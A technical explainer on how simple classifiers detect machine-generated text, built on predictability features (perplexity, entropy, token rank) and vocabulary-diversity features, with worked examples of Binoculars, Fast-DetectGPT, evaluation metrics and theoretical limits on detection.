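# Detecting machine-generated text with simple classifiers on predictability and diversity features: accuracy, limits and failure modes

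## How a simple detector turns a text into a verdict

Machine-generated text detection means working out, from the words alone, whether a document was written by a person or by a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Researchers call the two kinds of writing human text and machine text, and they call the model that produced a given machine text its generator. Teachers, editors and website moderators all have reasons to tell human text from machine text, and a sizeable research field works on doing this automatically.

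Detectors come in three main kinds. Simple classifiers compute some numbers from a text and pass them to a standard statistical method, which returns a label. Threshold scores, such as Binoculars, reduce the text to a single number and compare it with a cut-off. Fine-tuned neural networks are trained first on a large amount of text and then on labelled examples, without anyone choosing which features they use. Results for one kind often don't hold for another.

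Simple classifiers are the easiest to inspect because each input has a plain meaning. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) describes a typical one, which computes five numbers for each document: how varied the vocabulary is, how much the sentences differ in length, how predictable the words are, how far the use of common words like "the" and "of" differs from a human reference, and how deeply the grammar nests. A random forest of 200 decision trees then uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the text is machine-generated. Bigger detectors of this kind compute sixty numbers or several hundred, but these often include measures of predictability and vocabulary too.

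### Measuring predictability

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a model's vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. After "The cat sat on the", a model might give "mat" a probability of 0.3, "floor" 0.2 and "parliament" almost nothing. To write, the program picks one token from that list, adds it to the text and starts again. (Temperature and other sampling rules govern the picking.)

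Detection runs the same machinery over a text that already exists. The model reads the document from the start, and at each position the detector looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model in this role is a scoring model. The basic quantity is surprisal, the negative logarithm of that probability:

surprisal = −log₂ p(token | everything before it)

With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Take a text of four tokens to which the scoring model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125. The surprisals are 1, 2, 1 and 3 bits, and their mean is 1.75. Perplexity turns the mean back into something like a count:

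perplexity = 2^(mean surprisal) = 2^1.75 ≈ 3.4

So this text was about as hard to predict as one in which every token was a pick among 3.4 equally likely options. Low perplexity means predictable text. Many papers use natural logarithms and raise *e* instead of 2 to the mean, which gives the same perplexity. Perplexity can also be calculated without logarithms. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of its token probabilities, here 1/128, and perplexity is the inverse of that product's fourth root, because there are four tokens.

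Perplexity comes from an average of logarithms, so a few very unlikely tokens can move it, especially in a short text. Suppose a 100-token text has a mean surprisal of 2 bits, and so a perplexity of 4. Replacing one ordinary token with a misprint that has a one-in-a-million probability, or about 20 bits of surprisal, raises the perplexity to roughly 4.5. In a 20-token text with the same mean surprisal, the same misprint raises it to about 7.5.

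Two more numbers come out of the same pass. Token rank is the position of the actual token in the model's list, ordered from most to least probable, so rank 1 means that the writer used exactly the word the model put first. Entropy describes the list itself before anyone looks at the actual token:

entropy = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w), summed over every possible next token w

Entropy is the expected surprisal at a position. After "the United States of", nearly all the probability sits on one token, so entropy is close to zero; if sixteen tokens were equally likely, it would be 4 bits. Entropy is measured separately from surprisal because an unusual word is unremarkable where many words were plausible, but much stranger where the choice was nearly settled. In *GLTR*, Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) suspected that people fairly often use unusual words in these low-entropy positions and that generators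 avoid doing so. When they compared New York Times articles with output from GPT-2, a language model of that year, the newspaper text did use more low-ranked words, including in the low-entropy positions.

All of these numbers depend on the scoring model as well as the text. The scoring model is usually not the generator, since whoever runs the detector seldom knows what the generator was. GPT-2 has remained a popular scoring model because it is small and free. Perplexities from different scoring models are not on the same scale, so a cut-off tuned for one model is not valid for another.

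A 400-token text yields 400 surprisals, but a simple classifier needs the same fixed set of numbers for every document, so the surprisals have to be summarized. The mean is the most obvious summary, but there are others. Mindner, Schlippe and Schaaff (2023), in *Classification of Human- and AI-Generated Texts*, computed a perplexity for each sentence and kept the mean and the maximum. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, also worked sentence by sentence and added the variance, the standard deviation and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. They reasoned that machine text stays evenly predictable from one sentence to the next, whereas human text varies more.

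The most thorough version comes from Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), who rebuilt another team's 2023 contest detector in *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection*. For every token, they recorded the log-probability of the actual token, the log-probability of the most likely token and the entropy under each of four scoring models. This gave twelve series of numbers per text, and they added two more for word frequency and grammatical correctness. One of their variants then reduced each series to its mean, maximum, minimum and standard deviation, so that a document of any length became 56 numbers. These numbers don't capture order, so they are the same whether the surprising tokens are clustered together or scattered through the text. The contest system kept the order by feeding the whole sequence to a small neural network, so it is not a simple classifier.

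### Measuring vocabulary

Lexical diversity needs no language model, just counting. Linguists call each running word a token and each distinct word a type, an unlucky clash with the tokens of language models; vocabulary counts normally work on whole words. Labbé, Labbé and Savoy (2026), in *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?*, use the sentence "I saw a man with a saw" to show the difference. It has seven words and five distinct ones, since "a" and "saw" each occur twice. The type-token ratio (TTR) divides the second count by the first:

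TTR = V / N = 5/7 ≈ 0.71

where V is the number of distinct words and N the number of all words. Even here somebody had to make a choice. A count of dictionary entries, which separates the verb "see" from the tool, gives six.

The trouble with TTR is that it falls as texts get longer. A 100-word text might contain 60 distinct words, a ratio of 0.60. If the same writer continued in the same way to 400 words, the text might contain 160 distinct words, a ratio of 0.40. The ratio falls because words like "the" and "is" keep recurring and the topic's own vocabulary comes up early, so new words appear less and less often.

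Labbé and colleagues compared the candidates' vocabulary in the first US presidential debate of 2024. Trump spoke 8,064 words, 1,184 of them distinct, and Biden spoke 6,729, with 1,193 distinct. The ratios of distinct to total words are 0.147 and 0.177. Some of that gap comes from the difference in length. Using a model of how vocabulary grows over the course of a speech, they estimated that Trump would have used 1,062 distinct words if he had spoken only as many words as Biden. At that length his ratio would be about 0.158, which closes roughly a third of the gap.

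The problem is worse in detection because the documents are short and the two classes often differ in length. Baidya and colleagues note that language models' answers tend to be longer than human ones, so a detector that uses raw TTR can end up measuring length instead of style. To control for this, they paired each human answer with a machine answer within 20 percent of its word count.

Simple changes to the formula only partly remove the effect of length. Skurla and colleagues' feature list includes a "root" TTR, which divides V by the square root of N, and a logarithmic TTR, log V / log N. On the 100-word and 400-word texts above, the root version gives 6 and 8, so it rises with length instead of falling, and the logarithmic version gives 0.89 and 0.85, so it still falls slightly.

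A sturdier approach measures every text over the same stretch. The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) slides a window along the text one word at a time, computes the TTR inside each window and averages the results:

MATTR = (V₁ + V₂ + … ) / (n × (N − n + 1))

Here n is the window size, commonly 50 words, and V₁, V₂ and so on count the distinct words in successive windows. *MATTR User Manual* (Covington, 2007), the guide to an early program for computing MATTR, describes the measure as independent of text length. Bestgen, in *Estimating Lexical Diversity Using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)*, accepts that MATTR can compare texts of different lengths, but objects that words near the beginning and end of a text count for less because they fall inside fewer windows. Bestgen built an artificial 200-word text from a block of 48 words that occur once and one word repeated in all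 the remaining places, then moved the block along the text. MATTR ranged from 0.176 with the block at either end to 0.338 with the block in the middle, though the vocabulary never changed. Real texts are far less lopsided, but in 180 essays by learners of Italian, the words used once clustered at the edges in some essays and in the middle in others. MATTR also does not count any repetition further apart than the window, which may or may not be desirable.

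MTLD, the measure of textual lexical diversity, is the number of words a text can run before it becomes repetitive. The program keeps a running TTR from the first word, which starts at 1 and falls as words recur. When the ratio drops to 0.72, the program counts one "factor" and restarts the ratio at the next word. MTLD is the number of words divided by the number of factors, so a higher value means a more varied text. Leftover words at the end count as a fraction of a factor. In *Reviews Matter* (2018), which applied MTLD to 28 million chapters of fan fiction, that fraction is 0 when the leftover ratio is 1.00 and approaches 1 as the ratio nears 0.72. If the fraction rises linearly between those points, a leftover ratio of 0.86 counts as half a factor, and a 410-word text with five full factors and that leftover scores 410 / 5.5, or about 75.

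Since the result depends on where the counting starts, the usual practice is to go through the text forwards and backwards and average the two values. *PSI-Bench* (2026), a study of simulated patients, uses this formula and leaves out anyone with fewer than 100 words because MTLD is unstable on very short texts. MTLD also works poorly on texts that hardly repeat a word. A 300-word text that finishes with a ratio of 0.93 completes only a quarter of a factor, so its MTLD is 1,200, four times its own length. Human prose doesn't normally do this, but some machine text does, and then the value shows little except that the text is very strange.

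Two other counts appear often. One is the share of words that occur exactly once, which linguists call hapax legomena. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, define it as a share of the distinct words, though other authors divide by all words; the sentence about the man with the saw scores 3/5 on the first definition and 3/7 on the second. The other is Simpson's index, the probability that two words drawn at random from the text (putting the first one back) are the same word:

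D = Σ (share of the text taken up by word i)²

For the saw sentence this is 11/49, about 0.22. Unlike the other measures, it is lower for more varied texts. It is tiny for longer documents, and the human texts in the study by Dubois and colleagues average 0.0066.

### From numbers to a label

Once each document has been reduced to a row of numbers, the detector has to be trained on examples whose origin is known. Baidya and colleagues used, among other data, a public collection of questions answered by both people and ChatGPT. They computed 22 features for each answer, labeled it "human" or "machine", set aside a fifth of the answers for testing and trained several standard classifiers on the rest. Those 22 features did not include predictability, which was added later in a larger set of more than 60.

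The decision tree is the easiest of those methods to follow. It is a chain of yes-or-no questions about single features, which the training procedure chooses. With 100 training texts, 50 human and 50 machine, the procedure might try splitting them at a perplexity of 20 and find 40 machine and 10 human texts below the cut, with the reverse above it. It then measures how mixed each group is, commonly with Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares. Gini impurity is 0.5 for an even mix and 0 for a pure group, and this cut lowers it from 0.5 to 0.32 on both sides. The procedure tries every possible cut on every feature, keeps the one that lowers impurity most, and repeats the process within each of the two groups. It stops when a group is pure or the tree reaches a depth limit set by the builder. To classify a new text, the tree applies its questions until the text reaches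 a final group, or leaf, and gives it the majority label there.

A single deep tree is a poor detector because it keeps splitting until it has memorised the quirks of its training texts. A random forest combines many trees and makes them differ in two ways. Each tree trains on its own random sample of the training texts, drawn with replacement, so some texts appear more than once and a little over a third don't appear at all. Each split also considers only a few randomly chosen features. The trees therefore make different errors, and averaging their votes removes much of the error. If 150 of 200 trees vote "machine", the forest's score is 0.75. Baidya and colleagues grew 100 trees at most 10 questions deep for their 22 features, and 300 trees up to 12 deep for the larger set. Skurla and colleagues kept the contest team's settings of 200 trees and a depth limit of 60, which is so high that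 it barely restricts the trees.

Logistic regression is older and plainer. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds everything up and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p(machine) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Training sets the weights. Suppose the only feature is perplexity and z is 3 − 0.1 × perplexity. A text with perplexity 10 then gets a machine probability of 0.88, one with perplexity 30 gets 0.50 and one with perplexity 60 gets 0.05. The method is attractive largely because its weights are easy to interpret, but a rise in any one feature can move the probability in only one direction.

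A support vector machine treats each text as a point in space, with one axis per feature, and looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. In its basic form the boundary is flat. With an RBF kernel, which compares texts by their distance from one another, the boundary can curve and even enclose a separate region. A support vector machine does not produce probabilities on its own, so Baidya and colleagues fitted an extra step to convert its output. Because the method works on distances, a feature that runs into the thousands will outweigh one that runs from 0 to 1 unless someone rescales them first. Trees don't need this rescaling, because their cuts depend only on the order of the values.

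Boosted trees, usually built with XGBoost, also combine many trees but grow them one after another. Each new tree trains on the errors that remain after summing the earlier trees, and its contribution gets a small weight so that no single tree dominates. Unlike a random forest, which reduces the overfitting of its individual trees, boosting adds up shallow trees that fit poorly on their own until their sum fits the data closely. Baidya and colleagues used 400 trees of depth 6 and multiplied each one's contribution by 0.05.

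A decision tree can learn that both very low and very high values are suspicious, which a single cut-off cannot do. Dubois and colleagues had one generator answer the same prompts under 37 different settings. Their human texts had a mean perplexity of 14.32. Machine text averaged 4.10 at temperature 0.7, a fairly cautious setting, and 612.48 at 1.1, a looser one. A rule that labels everything below 10 as machine text catches typical output at 0.7 but misses typical output at 1.1, and reversing the rule does the opposite. A tree can catch both with two splits, one for each extreme. Boosted trees and a support vector machine with a curved boundary can also do this, but logistic regression can't unless its builder adds a feature such as the square of perplexity.

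The forest learns the upper cut only if the training texts include very unpredictable machine text. Trees do not extrapolate, so if every training text with a perplexity above 50 was human, a text at 600 lands in the same leaf as one at 60 and is classified as human, quite possibly with high confidence.

Trees can also make the effect of one feature depend on another. Given word count alongside TTR, a forest can learn that a ratio of 0.40 is ordinary in a 400-word text and odd in a 100-word one. But if the machine texts in training happen to be longer, it can also learn to treat length itself as a sign of machine authorship, so length matching still matters.

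### What the scores hide

The forest outputs a number between 0 and 1, and someone must choose the cut-off for labeling a text as machine-generated. The default is 0.5. Suppose a detector with that cut-off flags 50 of 1,000 human texts and 900 of 1,000 machine texts. Its false positive rate, the share of human texts it flags, is 5 percent. Its false negative rate, the share of machine texts it misses, is 10 percent. Its recall, the share of machine texts it flags, is 90 percent. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 900 out of 950, or about 95 percent. Its accuracy, the share of all its verdicts that are correct, is 92.5 percent.

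Accuracy and precision both depend on the mix of texts, and test sets are usually half human and half machine text. In a school where 100 of 2,000 essays are machine-generated, the same detector would catch 90 of them and wrongly flag 95 of the 1,900 human essays. Its accuracy would rise to almost 95 percent, but more than half of the essays it flagged would be human. The two error rates don't change with the mix, which is a good reason to prefer them. Neither means much without the other, though, because a detector can have a very low false positive rate and still miss nearly all machine text.

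F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either of them is low. For the detector above it is about 0.92. On balanced data, a detector that labels every text as machine still gets an F1 of 0.67 for the machine class. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the human and machine classes, which lowers that detector's score to 0.33, while random guessing gets about 0.5. Skurla and colleagues report macro F1 because it was the official score of the contest whose system they rebuilt. Macro F1 does not show which kind of error is more common. On balanced data, a detector that flags 5 percent of human texts and misses 10 percent of machine texts has the same macro F1 as one that flags 10 percent and misses 5. The second is twice as likely to flag a student's own writing, which matters if a flag can lead to a disciplinary hearing.

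AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, drops the cut-off altogether. Pick one machine text and one human text at random; AUROC is the chance that the machine text has the higher machine score. A value of 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. Values near 0 mean that the ranking is informative but upside down. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) contains an example, where the Binoculars score, a threshold method that takes a ratio of perplexities, reached an accuracy of 50.3 percent and an AUROC of 0.217. From the accuracy alone it looks like a coin toss. The AUROC shows that the score separated the classes to a fair degree and pointed the wrong way, so that reversing it would have given 0.783. (Reversing it after seeing the answers is no use to anyone, of course. The user would have to know the right direction beforehand.)

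AUROC does not show whether a detector's cut-off is well chosen. Baidya and colleagues trained a neural detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 model, on one collection of texts and tested it on another. Its AUROC was 0.876, but its accuracy was only 0.573. The average machine score was 0.9997 for machine texts and 0.85 for human ones. Machine texts mostly ranked higher, but nearly all texts scored above the cut-off of 0.5. If the detector caught practically all the machine texts, as their average suggests, it also flagged about 85 percent of the human texts. A better cut-off might help, but choosing one requires texts of known authorship similar to those being checked, and a user with an unfamiliar batch of essays usually has none.

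A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless at a low false positive rate. Suppose 5 percent of human texts score above every machine text and the other 95 percent score below every machine text. The AUROC is 0.95, but a cut-off that holds the false positive rate to 1 percent must fall among the highest-scoring human texts, so the detector catches no machine text. Researchers therefore report how much machine text a detector catches at a fixed false positive rate, often 1 percent. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, argues that this is the measure that matters wherever a verdict leads to an accusation, since a missed machine text does little harm and a wrongly accused author has a hard time proving authorship. The argument seems right for schools and publishers, but weaker for uses such as spam filtering. The measure also requires a large test set, because with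 200 human texts, a 1 percent rate rests on two documents.

### Where the approach came from

Gehrmann and colleagues released GLTR (Giant Language model Test Room) in 2019, and it made predictability features popular. It targeted GPT-2, which later models have long surpassed, and is now mainly of historical interest. GLTR coloured each word of a text by its rank under a scoring model, with green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple beyond that. Machine text came out mostly green and yellow, while human text had noticeably more red and purple, but GLTR did not itself classify the text.

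Gehrmann and colleagues tested the colours on 35 students, who had 90 seconds to judge a set of texts. The students were right 54 percent of the time without the colours and 72 percent with them. Some of that gain may be practice, because every student did the uncoloured round first and then had a short tutorial. The researchers also trained a logistic regression on the share of words in each of the four colours, using texts from four sources, and tested it on texts from two others. It reached an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.71 for a version that used only the average word probability and 0.63 for one that used the words themselves. The experiment was small, with 50 articles per source, but modern simple detectors have the same basic design.

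*The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Texts* (Tang, Chuang and Hu, 2023), a survey of the field, describes other early detectors that worked similarly. Solaiman and colleagues applied logistic regression to weighted counts of words and word pairs in GPT-2 text. Fröhling and colleagues built support vector machines and random forests on statistical and linguistic features to recognise text from GPT-2, GPT-3 and a news generator called Grover. These detectors too are of historical interest, as the generators are obsolete.

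GLTR was based on the explicit assumption that generators overuse the words a model ranks highest. Gehrmann and colleagues noted that in 2008 Lavergne and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in the fake text of the time, and they attributed the reversal to better language models.

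## Theory: why sampled text should be more predictable

GLTR assumed that generators overuse top-ranked words. Whether a generator does so depends on its probabilities and on the rule for choosing words from them, which the person running it can often change.

### Sampling rules

Pure sampling, the simplest rule, draws each token with the probability that the model gave it. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. If only three tokens can come next, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, pure sampling picks the first token half the time and greedy decoding always picks it. Neither rule is common in open-ended writing. Gallé, Rozen and colleagues (2021) note in *Unsupervised and Distributional Detection of Machine-Generated Text* that pure sampling matches human word frequencies closely but often produces incoherent text.

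Most programs therefore adjust the probabilities before drawing. Temperature, written T, does this with an exponent:

p_T(w) = p(w)^(1/T) / Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1, here and in the formulas below. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the three probabilities become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing by their sum gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Lowering the temperature brings sampling closer to greedy decoding, and temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution.

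Top-k sampling, which Fan and colleagues introduced in 2018, cuts off the end of the list:

p_k(w) = p(w) / Z if w is among the k most probable tokens, and 0 otherwise

Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, comes from Holtzman and colleagues and lets the length of the list vary:

p_p(w) = p(w) / Z if w is in the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p, and 0 otherwise

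With p at 0.7, the program keeps the first two of the three tokens, because 0.5 falls short of 0.7 and 0.8 doesn't. Where one continuation is nearly certain the set may hold a single token, and where many are plausible it may hold hundreds. (Gallé and colleagues write the condition as a running total of at most p, which would leave only the first token here.)

A repetition penalty, which Keskar and colleagues proposed in 2019, works on the raw scores that a model produces before converting them to probabilities. For each token that has already appeared, the usual software changes the score s as follows:

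s′ = s / θ if s is positive, and s × θ if s is negative

The penalty θ is slightly above 1, so a used token's score always falls. The new probabilities are e^(s′) / Z. Dubois and colleagues give a different formula, which raises a used token's probability to the power 1/θ. Taken literally, that would encourage repetition. With θ = 1.2, for example, a probability of 0.5 would rise to 0.56.

The table shows each rule applied to the three-token example. It gives surprisal under the model's original probabilities, because someone running a detector doesn't know which settings the writer of the prompt chose.

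| Setting | Probabilities used for drawing | Mean surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 | 1.31 bits |
| Temperature 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.49 bits |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0.44, 0.32, 0.24 | 1.55 bits |
| Top-k with k = 2, or top-p with p = 0.7 | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 1.28 bits |
| Repetition penalty 1.2, first token already used | 0.41, 0.36, 0.24 | 1.58 bits |

The last row assumes raw scores of 2.31, 1.80 and 1.39, which give the original probabilities.

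These rules also affect vocabulary. Truncation removes the least likely words at every position, and these usually include most rare words. A rare word can still appear where the context makes it likely, but the text as a whole uses fewer distinct words and repeats them more. A low temperature tends to do the same without ruling any word out. A repetition penalty does the reverse, because it makes every word the program has used less likely afterwards, including "the" and "of", and so pushes the program towards words it hasn't used. Dubois and colleagues found both effects in practice.

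### The basic comparison

Since entropy is expected surprisal, a token sampled at temperature 1 has an expected surprisal equal to the model's entropy, which is 1.49 bits in the example. In a real text, each token also changes the probabilities of all the later ones. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves that, despite this dependence, the mean surprisal of a sampled text converges to the average entropy of the distributions its tokens came from as the text gets longer. The proof requires only that non-zero token probabilities stay above some minimum, for example one in ten billion.

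Human text doesn't follow the model's probabilities, so its mean surprisal has two parts. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020), in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, write it as:

mean surprisal of human text = entropy of human text + divergence of human text from the model

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ h(w) log₂ (h(w) / p(w)), where h(w) is the probability that a human writer uses w and p(w) is the probability that the model assigns to it. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Machine text at temperature 1 is therefore more predictable than human text only if the model's entropy is smaller than the human entropy plus this divergence.

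Sampled text is not guaranteed to be more predictable than human text. Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while people use them with probabilities 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. Human text then has a mean surprisal of 1.38 bits under the model, the sum of its entropy (1.35 bits) and its divergence from the model (0.03 bits). Machine text averages 1.49 bits at temperature 1, which makes it less predictable than human text, and 1.31 bits at temperature 0.5, which makes it more predictable. If people instead used the tokens with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, their text would average 1.75 bits, and machine text would be more predictable at both temperatures.

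Training tends to close the gap at temperature 1. It lowers the model's surprisal on human text, and if the average entropy of the model's predictions differed from that surprisal, rescaling the scores would lower the surprisal further. The two should therefore be close in a well-trained model, at least on text like its training data. Further training, such as chatbot training, has other aims and can make them differ.

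In *Fast-DetectGPT*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) give another reason to expect a gap. A model learns how people write collectively, whereas each person writes from particular intentions, so machines should favour statistically likely words more than any individual does. This doesn't seem to be enough to produce a gap under pure sampling. If a model had learned the exact average of all writers, mean surprisal would be above the model's entropy for some writers and below it for others, but would equal the entropy over all writers together. The more convincing reason is that people usually run generators with a low temperature or some truncation, because the output reads better.

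In a short text, random variation can hide a real gap. In the example, the surprisal of a single token has a standard deviation of about 0.53 bits. If tokens were independent, the mean over 25 tokens would have a standard deviation of about 0.11 bits, as large as the gap between 1.38 and 1.49. Over 400 tokens it would fall to about 0.03 bits, and the gap would be easy to see.

### When the scoring model is not the generator

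So far the model measuring surprisal has been the one that wrote the text. When it isn't, machine text has a divergence term too. Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, show that the mean surprisal then converges to a cross-entropy, which is:

entropy of the generator + divergence of the generator from the scoring model

If a generator gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, its entropy is still 1.49 bits, because these are the same numbers in another order. But under the original scoring model, its text has a mean surprisal of 1.77 bits, well above the 1.38 bits of the first group of human writers, so a perplexity detector would classify it as human.

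Real models usually resemble each other more than this, since they are trained on similar text. Bao and colleagues rely on that resemblance when they score text with a substitute model. On passages from five older generators, including GPT-2, their detector averaged an AUROC of 0.989 when it used the generator itself for scoring and 0.968 when it used a substitute.

Radvand and colleagues use the convergence to test whether a particular model wrote a text. They subtract the model's average entropy over the text from the text's mean surprisal under that model, and a result near zero suggests that the model wrote it. They prove that both error rates fall exponentially with text length, provided the other possible source differs from the model by some minimum amount. But a source with different probabilities can have the same mean surprisal under the model. A writer who used the three tokens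 with probabilities 0.58, 0.12 and 0.30 would average 1.49 bits under the example model, the same as the model's own output, so a longer text wouldn't help a test based on that average.

The convergence results measure surprisal given the prompt, which a detector normally doesn't have, so there is a further mismatch even when the scoring model is the generator. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The word "capybara" is close to certain given that request but highly surprising without it. Falcon, the scoring model, gave the resulting passage a perplexity well above the average for both human and machine text. Conversely, a prompt of "1, 2, 3," may produce "4, 5, 6", which is extremely predictable whoever writes it.

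### How Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT correct for this

Binoculars divides the surprisal of a text by the surprisal that one would expect at the same positions. It uses two related models, q and r, which must share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens:

score = mean of −log q(actual token) / mean of Σ r(w) × (−log q(w))

The numerator is the mean surprisal of the text under q. The denominator is the average surprisal under q if r had chosen each token, which is the logarithm of what Hans and colleagues call cross-perplexity. They use Falcon-7B-Instruct as q and Falcon-7B, the version without instruction training, as r. A low score suggests that the text is machine-generated.

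Suppose an ordinary text has a mean surprisal of 2 bits where the expected value is 2.5, and a strange one has 4 where the expected value is 5. The ratio is 0.8 for both, although their raw perplexities are far apart. The capybara passage scored 0.73, below the cut-off of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly labelled it machine text.

The correction barely reduces the surprisal of the first "capybara", because the expected surprisal at each position comes from the words before it. Later sentences about the capybara are easier to predict, so in a longer passage the first mention has less effect on the average.

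Dividing by an expected value also doesn't remove the dependence on temperature. If q and r were both the three-token model, the denominator would be 1.49 bits, and text at temperatures 0.5, 1 and 1.5 would score 0.88, 1.00 and 1.04. Only the first score is below 0.901. Using two different models raises the denominator by the divergence of r from q. Hans and colleagues expect human text to differ from q more than r does, which should make human scores higher than machine scores. They report that the method works best when q and r perform similarly.

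Dubois and colleagues studied when this breaks down. Across their generation settings, the AUROC of Binoculars correlated at −0.85 with the divergence between its two models and at −0.91 with the entropy of q over the text. They conclude that strong disagreement between the models makes machine text look human. The explanation is probably slightly different, because more disagreement raises the score's denominator and so lowers the score. Very random text probably increases both the models' disagreement and its own surprisal, and the surprisal grows faster.

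Fast-DetectGPT subtracts where Binoculars divides:

score = (log p(text) − μ) / σ

At each position, the method samples alternative tokens from a sampling model, keeping the preceding text fixed, and computes their log-probabilities under the scoring model. μ is the average total log-probability of these alternatives and σ is its standard deviation. Bao and colleagues draw 10,000 sets of alternatives by default, but μ and σ can also be calculated exactly without sampling. A high score is evidence of machine-generated text.

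When one model does both jobs, the numerator is the text's total entropy minus its total surprisal. Neither part works nearly as well alone. On the five older generators, with each model scoring its own text, the average AUROC was 0.868 for likelihood, 0.505 for entropy and 0.989 for the combined score.

Purely sampled text should score about 0 here, since its surprisal equals its entropy. In the three-token example, 100 tokens at temperature 0.5 would score about 3.3. Bao and colleagues found that machine text clustered around 3 and human text around 0. The human scores fit a well-trained model whose entropy matches its surprisal on human text. The machine scores are too high for pure sampling, and truncation is the most likely cause, because the most widely used software library for running these models has long kept only the 50 most probable tokens by default.

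Both scores remain standard baselines. *SPADE* (2026) tests each with three pairs of models, from the Falcon, LLaMA-3.1 and Qwen3 families. It also tests a newer score based on how much a text's score changes between a high and a low temperature.

### The limit on any detector

A detector that uses features other than predictability might do better, but *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) derives an upper limit on the performance of any detector. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines TV as the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any single event, such as the text containing the word *delve* or a certain detector flagging it. TV ranges from 0 for identical distributions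 to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

Since a flag is an event, the share of machine texts that a detector catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. AUROC is the area under the curve of one rate against the other, so it can't exceed the area under that ceiling:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.1, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, barely better than guessing. With a TV of 0.5, the limit is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. Detection is harder still at low false positive rates. At a TV of 0.5, a detector that flags 1 percent of human texts can catch at most 51 percent of machine texts, and catching 90 percent would take a TV of at least 0.89.

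Sadasivan and colleagues show that for any distribution of human text, there is some machine distribution for which a detector reaches the AUROC limit, but the best detector often scores below it. The human writers with probabilities 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 are at a TV of 0.1 from the example model, which gives a limit of 0.595, but the best possible AUROC on a single token is about 0.55.

The pessimistic conclusion also depends on the premise that better models reduce TV. Sadasivan and colleagues call this premise intuitive but hard to check, because nobody can estimate the distance between whole distributions of text from a limited sample. In one of their two small experiments, larger neural networks came closer to an artificial language of three-token sequences. In the other, they sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups, and larger versions of GPT-2 were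 closer to human web text. Sorting tokens into groups can hide differences but can't create them, so the true distances may be much larger. Neither experiment covers chatbots, which are trained for other goals besides imitating human text.

The maximum accuracy is lower for simple classifiers than for classifiers that use the whole text. Reducing a document to five or sixty numbers can lower TV but never raise it, because any event defined on the numbers is also an event defined on the text. For example, the writer with probabilities 0.58, 0.12 and 0.30 has a TV of 0.18 from the model, but their mean surprisals are equal. Token counts would reveal the difference in a long enough text.

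### Longer texts and more of them

The ceiling applies to all the text the detector receives, and TV grows as it receives more. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) based their reply on this point in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. If a detector receives n independent samples, all from the same source, the TV between the human and machine collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, provided the TV for one sample isn't zero. The number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the value for one sample. A detector therefore needs four times as many samples when TV is 0.05 as when it is 0.1, and a hundred times as many when it is 0.01.

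An earlier result from Varshney and colleagues supports both sides of this dispute. They showed that, at a fixed false positive rate and for independent tokens, the share of missed machine texts shrinks roughly as 2^(−n × divergence), where n is the number of tokens. A model that predicts human text better has a smaller divergence, so its text is harder to detect, but with any positive divergence the share missed approaches zero as texts get longer. With the divergence of 0.03 bits from the example, the factor is about 1/8 after 100 tokens and about 1/4,000 after 400. These factors describe the rate of decline for long texts and don't predict the actual share missed.

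Sentences in a document depend on one another, so each adds less evidence than an independent sample would. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to this case and find that detection is still possible but needs more text as the dependence gets stronger. They also estimated the best possible AUROC from short word sequences in news and Wikipedia passages. It rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for six-word sequences, but this probably overstates the gain. They had 500 human and 500 machine passages from each source, and most six-word sequences occur only once in a collection that small, so even two samples of human writing would look very different.

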